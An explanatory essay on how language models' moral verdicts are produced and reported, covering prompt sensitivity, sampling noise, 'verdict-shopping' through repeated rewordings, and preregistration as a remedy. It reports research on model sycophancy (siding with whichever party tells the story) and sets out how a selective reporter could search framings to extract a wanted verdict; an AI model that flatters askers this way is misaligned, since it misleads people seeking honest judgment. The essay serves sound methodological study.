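# Preregistration, multiverse analysis and specification curves for reporting a language model's moral verdicts

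## How a question to a language model becomes a moral verdict

A large language model is a program that continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next. Companies train such models to answer questions, and people ask them moral questions about matters ranging from quarrels between partners to well-known philosophical dilemmas. A moral verdict is a model's answer to a moral question once someone has sorted it into a category such as permissible, impermissible, no clear answer or refusal.

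A language model often gives a different moral verdict when the same question is worded differently. This allows verdict-shopping, which means trying several wordings and reporting only one that gave the wanted answer. Psychologists faced a similar problem with flexible statistical analysis in the 2010s, and some of their remedies may carry over. Preregistration is a public, time-stamped plan made before the data exist. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run a study under every combination of reasonable choices and report all the results. A specification curve charts those results in order of size. How much these practices can help with moral verdicts depends on how the verdicts are produced.

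### From the prompt to the text

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. One dilemma, posted in early 2025, came from someone whose girlfriend gets anxious after caffeine. The writer had tried to nudge her away from a cup of Earl Grey, and she felt judged.

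The prompt is the whole text that goes to the model. Here it contained the post and instructions to pick one of the forum's labels for who was at fault and explain the choice. A prompt in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) instead casts the model as an impartial moral evaluator and allows two answers, ACCEPTABLE and UNACCEPTABLE. OpenAI warns its customers that even a single extra space or hidden character can change the output.

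Part of the prompt may come from someone other than the person asking. A system prompt contains instructions that a researcher, or the company behind a product, places before the user's message, and chatbot users normally don't see it. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved their instructions from the user's message into the system prompt, 22.5% of the verdicts on unaltered dilemmas changed. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, sent 1.35 million requests to ten models without a system prompt, except for one line about format for two Google models. Huang also set aside an earlier batch of data because the software that sent the requests had added its own context, which shifted one model's measured stance by an average of 0.335 on a scale from −1 to 1.

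From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This is sampling. Temperature, written T, is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The model produces a raw score z for each token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

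pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the next token has to be ACCEPTABLE or UNACCEPTABLE, and at temperature 1 the probabilities are 60% and 40%. At temperature 0.5 they become 69% and 31%, and at temperature 2 they become 55% and 45%. As the temperature approaches 0, ACCEPTABLE comes out every time, just as it would if the model had been nearly certain at temperature 1. For similar reasons, Miller (2024) advises in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* against lowering the temperature just to get steadier results. In one of Miller's examples, a model that averages two-thirds on a set of true-or-false questions at temperature 1 scores three-quarters at temperature 0.

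Temperature can affect a model's answers considerably. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) ran an insider-trading scenario 300 times per model at each temperature. One model's results moved by up to 48 percentage points as the temperature changed, while three other models refused the scenario at every temperature. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always expressed indecision about who should receive a kidney at temperature 2, but Gemma-3-27B showed no significant change.

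Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* requires customers to leave it out of their requests and states that they cannot switch off the reasoning these models produce before answering. The models also sample this reasoning token by token, so an early token can lead to a different conclusion.

Even where temperature 0 is available, it does not guarantee the same answer every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to changes in server traffic. A server processes requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and the batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studied such variation across several kinds of chip and found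 that it was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. When a model does not strongly favor one verdict on a moral question, the probabilities of the verdict tokens will often fall in that middle range.

### From the text to a category

A person or program still has to turn the text into a verdict. If the prompt required a label, a few lines of code can extract it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used five categories: narrator at fault, other person at fault, everyone at fault, no one at fault, and no verdict. For the quarrel over tea, three of the four models gave "no one at fault" and one gave a verdict against the girlfriend.

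Free-text replies are harder to sort. When the same researchers sent only the dilemma, with no instructions, 21% of the replies ended up under "no verdict", compared with 2% or less in two formats that required a label. Another model did the sorting. Two people checked 100 of the replies, and agreement was only 66.1% on the five categories but 88.7% on whether the narrator was to blame. In Huang's study, two judge models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the free-text replies that both had scored, and every disagreement was over whether the reply committed to a decision. Agreement was probably higher there because Huang's prompts required a choice between two courses of action, whereas the forum posts were sent without instructions and the replies had to be sorted into five categories.

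A refusal is an outcome of its own. The model may write that it will not judge the matter, or a safety classifier, a separate program that screens requests and replies, may stop the exchange. Anthropic marks the classifier's refusals with a code and lets customers have declined requests rerun automatically on another model. A researcher who turns that option on may publish a verdict under the wrong model's name. Refusals can also depend on settings seemingly unrelated to the moral question. Huang found that, on two dilemmas about a vet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of 480 rating requests in two configurations and none in a third, which gave the model a fixed budget for reasoning.

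Researchers have to choose whether to include refusals in the total when they calculate the share of each verdict. Suppose 100 runs produce 40 answers of "permissible", 20 of "impermissible" and 40 refusals. "Permissible" then makes up 40% of all runs, or 67% of the runs that gave a verdict. Either figure is defensible, but a reader who sees only the 67% will overestimate how consistently the model answered "permissible".

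### Why a verdict is a share of runs

Because sampling is random, a model can answer the same question differently each time. The verdict share, which is the proportion of repeated runs of one framing that give a particular verdict, is therefore more informative than a single answer. A framing is one complete way of putting the question, including its wording, viewpoint, order of options, answer format, system prompt and sampling settings.

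On many questions, the share of runs in which a model answers yes is close to 0 or 100%. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 scenarios to five models, three times each, with more and with less reasoning. The yes-or-no verdict varied across the three runs on between 0 and 7 scenarios, depending on the model and the mode. Three runs can miss variation, though, because a model whose answers split evenly will still give three matching ones a quarter of the time.

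The standard error measures how far an observed share typically strays from the true one by chance. For a share p observed over n runs it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Miller uses this formula for n different questions, but it also applies to n independent runs of one framing. With p = 0.5 and n = 100, it gives √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so an observed 50% is compatible with a true share from about 40% to 60%. Halving that interval takes four times as many runs. The standard error is smaller for lopsided shares, falling to 3 points at p = 0.9. At p = 1 the formula gives zero, which is too low, because a framing with a 3% chance of the other verdict will still produce the same verdict in all 100 runs about one time in twenty.

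In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, repeated batches of 300 runs at one temperature differed by 3 to 10 points. Chance could account for most of that spread. For a model that splits evenly between two verdicts, the formula gives a standard error of 2.9 points at that batch size, and the highest and lowest of six batches would differ by about 7 points on average.

Changing the framing does something else: it can move the true share itself, and no number of extra runs will average that away. In the case of the tea, van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. (One can argue that the new line tells the model something about the narrator, and so changes the question a little.)

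To separate a framing effect from noise, one compares the gap between the two shares with its standard error, √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For two framings with shares near 50% and 100 runs each, the standard error is about 7 points, so a gap of less than 14 points could easily be chance. Across all their dilemmas, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the models' verdicts differed between identical reruns in 8.3% of cases. Trivial edits to the story flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than noise, while retelling it from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Huang, working with numerical ratings, found that for the median configuration, about 90% of the variation between differently worded versions of a question came from the wording and 10% from repetition. Running one prompt a thousand times therefore gives a precise result for that prompt, but that result may be a poor guide to how the model responds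 to another wording.

### What people use a verdict to support

The person who wrote about the tea wanted to know what to do. Someone who asks a chatbot for such advice usually gets one response to one framing, their own account of the quarrel. The verdict share shows how easily the advice could have been different. Whether the advice is good depends on the reasons behind it, which the share does not measure.

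Researchers and safety testers more often use verdicts as evidence of the values a model has. For this use, verdicts must be stable across framings as well as across runs. A model that answers yes to "do you approve?" should answer no to "do you oppose?", and Huang found large departures from that pattern. The largest was in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off. Most of that departure came from a tendency to answer "no" whatever the question, and the rest from a tendency to choose the option printed last. A researcher who asked only a single yes-or-no question would have mistaken those tendencies for a moral position.

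The third and most demanding use of a verdict is as a stand-in for what careful moral reflection would conclude. This use matters to proposals that would let models' reasoning help define what AI should serve, instead of having people settle it in advance. A verdict that changes with the order of the options is hardly the product of reflection, but a stable one may be no better, because training can make a model consistently wrong. Huang says explicitly that coherent answers do not establish moral competence.

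### Choices, p-hacking and forking paths

Before reporting a language model's moral verdict, researchers choose the wording of the question, the system prompt, the temperature, the number of runs, the rule for sorting replies and how to treat refusals. Methodologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. Each choice has several defensible options, and the one selected may change the result.

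The best-known abuse of this freedom is p-hacking, in which a researcher varies the analysis until a result reaches statistical significance, then reports only that analysis. A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Twenty independent analyses of pure noise therefore have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result.

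Analysis choices can bias a result without anyone intending it. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that this can happen even when researchers perform a single analysis, if its details depend on the data. Suppose a researcher runs one prompt 100 times and finds 15 replies along the lines of "understandable, though not ideal". The researcher reads them, decides that they amount to "permissible", and reports the resulting share of "permissible" verdicts. If the other 85 replies had leaned the opposite way, counting the 15 as "impermissible" might have seemed just as natural. The data therefore helped to determine the analysis, even though the researcher ran only one. Gelman (2018) worried that talk of cheating leads honest researchers to overlook this problem and conclude that their work is fine because they know they have not p-hacked.

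## Verdict-shopping and how much room it has

Suppose a campaigner for assisted dying asks a model ten versions of a question about a terminally ill patient. The model answers "impermissible" to eight and "permissible" to two. The campaigner publishes one of the two "permissible" answers, with the exact prompt and the name of the model. Everything in the report is true, and a reader who reruns the prompt may well get the same answer. But the reader can't tell from the report that eight of the ten versions produced the opposite verdict.

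This is verdict-shopping. It is easy to confuse with several related problems, which call for different remedies.

### Related problems

Prompt sensitivity is a model's tendency to answer differently when the wording changes, and it exists whether or not anyone exploits it. If the campaigner had published all ten answers, readers would have learned how sensitive the model was, and there would have been no verdict-shopping.

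People also rewrite prompts for good reasons. A researcher may find that the model has misread who did what, or that it writes an essay when the prompt asked for a label. Fixing such faults is honest if the researcher would have made the same change after the opposite verdict. But people tend to look harder for faults in a prompt when they dislike its result, so a series of sensible corrections can still move the result towards the verdict they wanted.

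*One prompt is not enough* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. Most models' published scores were higher than their median scores across a range of prompts. The paper calls selectively reporting one favourable prompt "prompt hacking". This can happen unintentionally, when a developer reports the prompt that worked best during development. A higher score on these benchmarks could mean a better prompt, because they have right answers, but a researcher studying a moral dilemma has no such score for choosing between prompts.

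Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the person asking. A shopper can exploit it by telling the story from the favoured side, but many prompt effects don't come from sycophancy. Huang's questions expressed no opinion, yet the answers still changed with the order and labels of the options. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, by rewarding the arguments that the model itself rated best. On highly ambiguous dilemmas, the share of verdicts that flipped when the two options swapped places fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. Moral sycophancy, which here meant siding with the narrator whichever party told the story, fell only from 45.3% to 44.0%.

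### The parallel with p-hacking

A verdict-shopper searches through prompts for the verdict they want, much as a p-hacker searches through analyses for a significant result, but doesn't need a significance test. The p-hacker often has a single dataset, and collecting more data takes time and money, whereas each new prompt to a language model produces new data within seconds. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) makes this point about research that uses models to generate or label data, where a researcher can run, inspect and revise the analysis immediately and repeatedly once a company has released the model.

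Kosch and Feger (2025) developed the comparison with p-hacking in *Prompt-Hacking*, an opinion piece for computing researchers. They were worried that scientists who use language models to analyse data can keep adjusting the prompt until the output supports their hypothesis. They call this PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes", after HARKing, the older practice of inventing a hypothesis once the results are in. The number of possible prompts is unlimited, small changes can alter the result, and researchers often don't report the prompts that failed.

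They consider prompt-hacking worse than p-hacking in two respects. They argue that statistical tests are neutral tools that people misuse, while training has already shaped what a model will say, so even using it correctly guarantees nothing. They also hold that other researchers can uncover p-hacking by reproducible means, but that a language model's output varies too much to uncover prompt-hacking the same way. Their advice on using a model for most data analysis is "just don't do it". They say researchers who do use one should preregister the prompts and record every later change.

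A language model's single answer may not repeat, but its verdict share over a few hundred runs will, within a calculable margin, so varying output is a weaker objection than it looks. P-hacking is often hard to detect from a published paper because the paper omits the discarded analyses. The advice to avoid language models doesn't apply when the model's own verdict is the subject of the research.

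A more important difference between p-hacking and shopping for moral verdicts is that moral verdicts have no agreed true value to check them against. A p-hacked finding usually implies something about future data, so a larger study can show that the effect is absent. If a scientist has used a model to sort interviews, people can sort a sample by hand and compare the results. But if someone reports that a model judged assisted dying permissible, no later measurement will show that assisted dying is impermissible.

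Others can check whether the model gives the same verdict under other framings. The campaigner's fault was to present an unusual answer as the model's view, which misrepresents the model even if assisted dying is permissible. A shopped verdict would look odd at once on a moral question whose answer nearly everyone accepts. Shopping is hardest to notice on contested questions, where verdicts also vary most.

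### Everyday dilemmas, rewritten

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, whose Reddit dilemmas included the quarrel over tea, measured how often rewriting a dilemma changes a model's verdict. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all released between September 2024 and April 2025. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways. Three were surface edits that removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant detail. Two varied the viewpoint; one kept the first person but dropped Reddit's vocabulary, and the other retold the story in the third person. The other six added a line meant to sway the verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict.

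The researchers ran each original dilemma three times and took the most common verdict as the reference. They counted a rewrite as a flip if it drew a different verdict. In a separate test with a smaller sample, they kept the dilemma the same and changed the format of the request.

| Model | Any of three identical runs differed | Surface edits | Change of viewpoint | Explanation before verdict | Instructions in system prompt | No instructions |
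|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

The rates for surface edits and identical runs are similar but not directly comparable. The identical-run rate, in the first column, counts a dilemma if one of three runs differed from the others, which happens more often than a single run departing from the usual verdict. With two possible verdicts, the rate for a single run would be between a third and two-thirds of the figure in the table, or roughly 3 to 6% overall. Surface edits may therefore have changed verdicts slightly more often than a rerun would.

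Third-person retelling flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and the plainer first-person version flipped 21.3%. Both rates are well above the noise. However, the instructions and verdict labels changed along with the viewpoint. Plain descriptions of fault replaced Reddit's acronyms, which may explain some of the flips.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested formats on 1,200 original and rewritten texts. Verdicts from two formats that required a label agreed 67.6% of the time. Verdicts matched across all three alternatives to the standard format in only 35.7% of cases. However, one of those alternatives gave no instructions, and a model sorted the replies. In a check of 59 replies, that model agreed with one human rater on only 48% and with the other on 56%, so sorting errors probably account for part of the mismatch. Across the three formats that required a label, including the standard one, 35.2% of verdicts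 on unaltered dilemmas changed.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's sampling makes it hard to judge their conclusion that the format matters more than anything else they varied. In the full set, 55.6% of verdicts put the other person at fault, and those were by far the most stable. The smaller sample had equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so a larger share of its cases were fragile.

### Where the flips concentrate

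Verdicts against the other person flipped in 8.9% of cases when the story changed. The paper gives two rates for "no one at fault", 30.2% and 54.0%, both more than three times as high. To test whether ambiguity explains the difference, the researchers ran 200 dilemmas 15 times each and computed the normalized entropy of the verdicts, which is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if the runs divide evenly among the five categories. The predicted chance that rewriting the story would flip a verdict rose from 15 to 25% at an entropy of 0.05 to between 35 and 55% at 0.4, depending on the model.

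Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, found a similar concentration with a different method. They wrote two versions of each dilemma, in which doing nothing led to opposite outcomes. For example, in one version a friend will put down an injured deer only if told to, and in the other the friend will do it unless stopped. It is open to dispute whether both versions pose the same moral question. They then selected 218 dilemmas on which a model playing adherents of rival ethical theories had favoured opposite outcomes. Eight models chose inaction in both versions of about 30% of these dilemmas, compared with about 12% of a sample of the rest.

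Huang fitted an equation that shows why close questions would be the easiest to move. Let θ be a model's stance on a dilemma, running from −1 to 1, which Huang estimated from numerical ratings. Let m be the push that a framing gives, and s the width of the zone in which the answer turns from one verdict to the other. The probability of a given verdict under two opposed framings is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s))

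If m and s are both 0.2, a model with no leaning (θ = 0) gives the verdict 73% of the time under one framing and 27% under the other. A model with a strong leaning (θ = 0.8) gives it 99% and 95% of the time. The push from the framing is the same in both cases, but it changes the usual answer only when the model has no leaning.

### Relabelling the options

Some framings change only the labels. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study by Takemoto that gave language models the Moral Machine scenarios. In these scenarios, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the model must choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", which differ in which group dies.

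Oh and Demberg first found a flaw in how the earlier study generated its scenarios. The program distributed the characters unevenly between the two cases, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to prefer saving pets over people and men over women. LLaMa2-7B chose "Case 1" disproportionately often. When Oh and Demberg renamed the cases "(A)" and "(B)", it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

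They then balanced the scenarios and tested four open models from 2023 and 2024. Renaming the cases changed 53% of LLaMa2-7B's choices, 38% of Mistral-7B's, 36% of LLaMa3-8B's and 20% of LLaMa3.1-70B's. They tried 16 prompts in all, combining the two styles of label with changes such as a different order or separator. LLaMa3.1-70B, the largest model, gave the same answer under all 16 in 12.6% of scenarios, and no other model did so in more than 1.3%. In the remaining 87% of scenarios, someone who tried all 16 prompts could have obtained either answer from LLaMa3.1-70B. These figures include ordinary run-to-run variation, since the models ran at temperature 0.6.

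Another experiment gave the models an easy choice between killing people and sparing them. LLaMa3.1-70B was right 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters, so it could follow the instructions, but it was right under all 16 prompts in only 64.5% of scenarios. Its worst prompt listed option (B) before option (A), an unusual layout that cut accuracy to 79%. Oh and Demberg conclude that such models are incapable of complex moral reasoning. Their results are good evidence against inferring a preference from one prompt, but the models had to answer in one word, which left little room for reasoning.

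### Newer models

All of those models are old by the standards of late 2026, and many models now reason before answering. Reasoning helps only partly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models of their period, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and still found a flip rate of 19.4% on the 1,200 texts.

Huang's tests in 2026 included Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3 Flash. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one effect of word, position, label or verdict. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna hardly changed its stance when the question switched from "approve" to "oppose", so it would have passed a simple check. But when the options had neutral labels, it leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was among the steadiest, with only small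 effects. Someone shopping for a verdict would have much less room with that model and setting, at least with the changes of form that Huang tried.

Other changes can still have large effects. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tested nine frontier models as agents in three workplace dilemmas. In one, a chemical leak is spreading and the agent has orders to wait for legal review. Each dilemma had five paraphrases that kept every number and morally relevant fact, and each model ran each version 100 times. Paraphrasing alone changed the rate of one action by as much as 99 percentage points. This is the largest of well over a hundred comparisons, so it is weak evidence of the typical effect, but with 100 runs per version the difference is too large to be due to chance.

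*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared advice on high-stakes decisions when the same odds were presented as gains or as losses. The recommendation changed category in 33% of cases for GPT-5 and 23% for both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These were not strictly moral verdicts, and some of the changes would have occurred if the same prompt had been rerun. None of these experiments included the flagship models released in autumn 2026, so the room for verdict-shopping with those models is unknown.

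### The arithmetic of a search

Suppose a model's usual verdict on a dilemma is not the one the shopper wants, and that each new framing has a probability q of producing the wanted verdict. One framing fails with probability 1 − q. If the framings are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.075, the flip rate for surface edits, ten tries have a 54% chance of flipping the verdict at least once. The type of framing matters more than the number of tries. At the 24.3% flip rate for changes of viewpoint, three tries have a 57% chance.

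Surface edits succeed partly because verdicts vary from run to run, and a shopper can exploit that variation just as well by resubmitting an unchanged prompt. Reporting each verdict's share over many runs removes this advantage. If a framing gives the wanted verdict in 7.5% of runs, an honest report of 100 runs will show that verdict about 7 or 8 times, however often the shopper tries.

The formula also treats every dilemma as equally easy to flip, but the evidence on ambiguity suggests that some flip more easily than others. Suppose half the dilemmas never flip and the other half flip with probability 0.15 on each try. The average flip rate is still 7.5%, but ten tries produce at least one flip in 80% of the flippable half and none of the rest, or 40% overall. This success rate is lower than the formula gives because extra tries have no effect on the dilemmas that never flip.

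The half-and-half split is invented, but it fits one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results well. Each dilemma went through three surface edits with four models, which gave it 12 chances to flip. If each chance independently had a 7.5% probability of producing a flip, about 39% of dilemmas would never flip. Under the half-and-half split, 57% would never flip, and the actual figure was 59%.

A flip can also go in a direction the shopper doesn't want. Of the flips that followed changes to the story, 58% altered whether the narrator was to blame, and the rest moved between two verdicts on the same side. If a shopper cares about the narrator's blame and 58% of flips are useful, the chance of success after ten tries drops from 40% to 30%.

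| Framings tried | Every dilemma flips at 7.5% | Half never flip, half flip at 15% | The same, with 58% of flips useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 28% | 18% |
| 10 | 54% | 40% | 30% |
| 20 | 79% | 48% | 42% |
| 50 | 98% | 50% | 49% |

A shopper who knows which way a framing tends to push verdicts can do better than this. In a sample that began with about equal numbers of verdicts blaming and clearing the narrator, changes of format moved 1,715 from blaming to clearing and only 395 the other way. Guessing can also backfire, as when adding a line in which narrators defended themselves raised the share of verdicts against them by 1.9 percentage points.

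Similar framings reduce the shopper's chance of success. If ten framings consist of five pairs that always give matching answers, the shopper has really made five tries, and the chance falls from 54% to 32%. If all ten always agree, it falls to 7.5%. In Oh and Demberg's data, multiplying the rates at which LLaMa3.1-70B kept its original answer under each of the other 15 prompts gives 2.4%, so if the framings were independent, about 98% of scenarios would have yielded both answers. The observed figure was 87%. Framings that push a model toward opposite answers raise the chance of success. For example, if a model always picks the option printed last, swapping the order yields both verdicts in two tries.

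Researchers are unlikely to run out of framings to try. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that choices of prompt, model, sampling, retries and sorting rule multiply. Five wordings, two orders, two label styles, three system prompts and two sorting rules make 120 combinations, which an AI agent could work through unattended. In the half-and-half example, though, 20 tries have nearly the same effect as 50, because by then almost every dilemma that can flip has flipped.

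To change verdicts that surface edits don't change, a shopper needs a different kind of framing, such as a new viewpoint. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, 59% of dilemmas kept their verdicts under every surface edit. Changing the viewpoint flipped verdicts on some of these, equal to 37.9% of all dilemmas, which leaves about 21% that withstood both kinds of change. With four models and five rewrites, a shopper would have seen at least one changed verdict on roughly four dilemmas in five, though not always the one they wanted.

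## Fixing the prompts in advance

A campaigner who has seen ten answers from a model can choose which one to publish. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by making researchers choose their prompts before there are any answers. They post their plan, run the study, and report every departure from it.

Medical researchers set up the first registries in the 1960s to help recruit patients for clinical trials, and only later saw that registries could also counter the habit of leaving disappointing results unpublished. According to Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, the modern practice began in parapsychology, where a journal editor introduced it in 1974. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language software.)

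A registered report adds peer review to preregistration. The researchers send their plan to a journal, reviewers criticise it, and the editors provisionally accept the paper before the researchers run the experiment, so acceptance cannot depend on the results. In a study of moral verdicts, reviewers could also insist on a prompt wording that the researchers would rather leave out.

### What the plan has to contain

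In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, a critique of preregistration, the philosopher Maziarz quotes a standard under which an ideal preregistration describes every step from the hypothesis to the final report and allows only one way of carrying out each step. For a moral verdict, that means specifying at least the seven items below. The example is invented, and its claim is that a particular model considers it permissible for a doctor to help a terminally ill patient die at the patient's request.

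| Item | Vague entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | "Neutral questions about assisted dying" | Full text of four prompts, each with the options in both orders; no system prompt; the code that sends the requests |
| Model | "A leading chatbot" | A named model snapshot, with all requests sent from 1 to 3 March |
| Settings | "Default settings" | Temperature 1, medium reasoning, a limit of 2,000 tokens |
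| Number of runs | "Several runs per prompt" | 400 runs per prompt, half in each order, and no more whatever the result |
| Sorting rule | "We will classify the answers" | Code reads the label on the last line; two people who cannot see the prompt sort any reply without a label |
| Refusals | "We will exclude unusable answers" | Refusals stay in the total and form their own category |
| Result against the claim | "We expect the model to find it permissible" | "Permissible" makes up less than 60% of all runs on any of the four prompts |

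A model snapshot is a dated version that the provider says is fixed, although the provider of a closed model may still change or withdraw it.

Each vague entry lets the researcher make a decision after seeing the results. Suppose a researcher promised only to "exclude unusable answers" and the model often refuses. The researcher can then decide whether refusals count as unusable, and that choice can determine whether "permissible" passes the 60% mark.

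The last row matters because "we expect the model to find it permissible" fits almost any outcome. A researcher could count a 51% share of "permissible" verdicts as success, or point to the one prompt out of four that gave 80%. With 400 runs, the 95% confidence interval around a share near 60% extends about 5 percentage points either way, so a clear failure to meet the adequate entry's criterion would be hard to attribute to chance.

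Researchers can only register choices they know they are making. Maziarz describes a study of a preregistered clinical trial in the Netherlands, where the investigators made some decisions without considering alternatives. Huang had a similar problem when the software that sent the requests added its own context to them. Registering the code as well as the prompts would at least let others find such an addition.

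### The argument and its weak premise

The case for preregistration has four premises:

1. A study of moral verdicts involves choices with several defensible options, and some of these choices change the verdict.
2. Researchers who know what each option yields can pick the one that gives the verdict they want, with or without meaning to.
3. When researchers register the plan, the data do not yet exist, so they cannot know what each option yields.
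4. Researchers then follow the plan or report where they departed from it, and readers can check.

If all four are true, the results cannot have influenced the choice of framing.

The experiments on prompt wording support the first premise, and work on statistical analysis shows how much such choices can distort results. Maziarz cites a 2011 simulation by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn in which flexibility in five decisions raised the false-positive rate from 5% to over 60%.

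Researchers do not always follow their preregistered plans. Maziarz reports that, in one review, about half of preregistered psychology experiments did not report all their planned hypotheses. A comparison of 300 psychology papers with their registrations found frequent undisclosed departures. However, a study of field experiments in economics concluded that a sufficiently detailed analysis plan can meaningfully reduce p-hacking.

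Preregistration assumes that the data do not yet exist, and this is its hardest assumption to meet with language models. A clinical trial has a clear deadline for registering, which is before the first patient receives treatment. Søgaard and colleagues find no such deadline in language research. They imagine Hippocrates studying ten soldiers with brain injuries. He could examine one soldier, form a hypothesis and register a test on the other nine. Or he could examine all ten, register the hypothesis that fits, and test it on the same data.

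A researcher can quickly and cheaply test prompts on a released model before registering a plan. Ten framings with 20 runs each make 200 requests, which software can send in minutes. The researcher could then register the framing that gave "permissible" most often, complete every item in the table, and run the study as planned. The plan would predate the official data, and nothing in it would reveal the private pilot.

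The official run does correct for luck in the pilot. Suppose ten framings all have a true share of 50% "permissible" verdicts, and the researcher tries each one ten times. Any one framing has a 5.5% chance of giving "permissible" eight times or more, so there is a 43% chance that at least one will look that favourable. In 400 new runs, its share will fall back to about 50%. But if a framing really moves the share to 80%, the new runs will show about 80% again, and they won't reveal that the researcher chose an unusually favourable framing.

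*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) reports a registered run that closely matched its disclosed pilot. Wu and Shi studied the motives that Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, attributes to a doctor who reports a colleague's fraud. They compared the model's ratings with readings from its internal activity, on a scale where 0 stands for texts stating the opposite motive and 1 for texts stating the motive itself. After developing the method in the pilot, they registered their hypotheses and ran 200 new simulated respondents per condition. In the conditions that decided the test, the ratings for duty and concern for others exceeded the internal readings by 0.5 to 0.7, and these differences were within 0.02 of those in the pilot.

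This close match is unsurprising, because each simulated respondent was a short description of a person's age, gender and student status at the start of the prompt, and these details hardly affected the answers. The registered test therefore had little chance of failing. Wu and Shi reported the pilot, so readers can allow for this. If they hadn't, the result would have looked like a successful prediction.

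### Possible repairs

One reply is to require researchers to disclose their pilots, including every framing they tried and the results. This makes it harder to drift into selective reporting, because a researcher who leaves something out has to make a false statement. However, readers can't verify that there were no other pilots. The provider may have request logs, but a researcher can use several accounts or run an open model on a private computer.

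Another reply is to write the dilemmas after registering the plan. In Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue for and against preregistration, the defender argues that it would be good if the practice led researchers to create new test data. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) registered *Principled Under Pressure*, a study of moral judgment and action, before any of its scenarios existed. Claude and GPT models then each wrote half the scenarios under one fixed set of instructions, and neither was among the models tested.

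If the dilemmas are written after registration, a researcher can't have tried prompts on them, but may still know how a framing tends to push verdicts. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, for instance, changes of format mostly moved verdicts towards clearing the narrator. Someone who had learned this from old dilemmas could register a favourable format for new ones. The plan also has to fix how many dilemmas the writers will produce and when they may reject one. Otherwise, researchers could search for favourable dilemmas instead of favourable prompts. New dilemmas don't help when the claim concerns one particular question, such as assisted dying.

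A third party with no interest in the verdict could run the study instead. This would prevent secret reruns and undisclosed changes after registration. It would not help if the campaigner supplied a prompt that had already produced the desired verdict in private tests, so the third party should also write the framings, using a plain description of the moral question. Researchers could also register a plan for a model that its developer has not yet released, which would restore the assumption that the data do not exist at registration.

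### Committing blindly to one answer

A researcher who registers a plan honestly, without first running a private pilot, can still report a misleading verdict. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) points out that several valid analyses of the same data may lead to different conclusions. A researcher who registers only one of them commits to its conclusion before knowing what it is.

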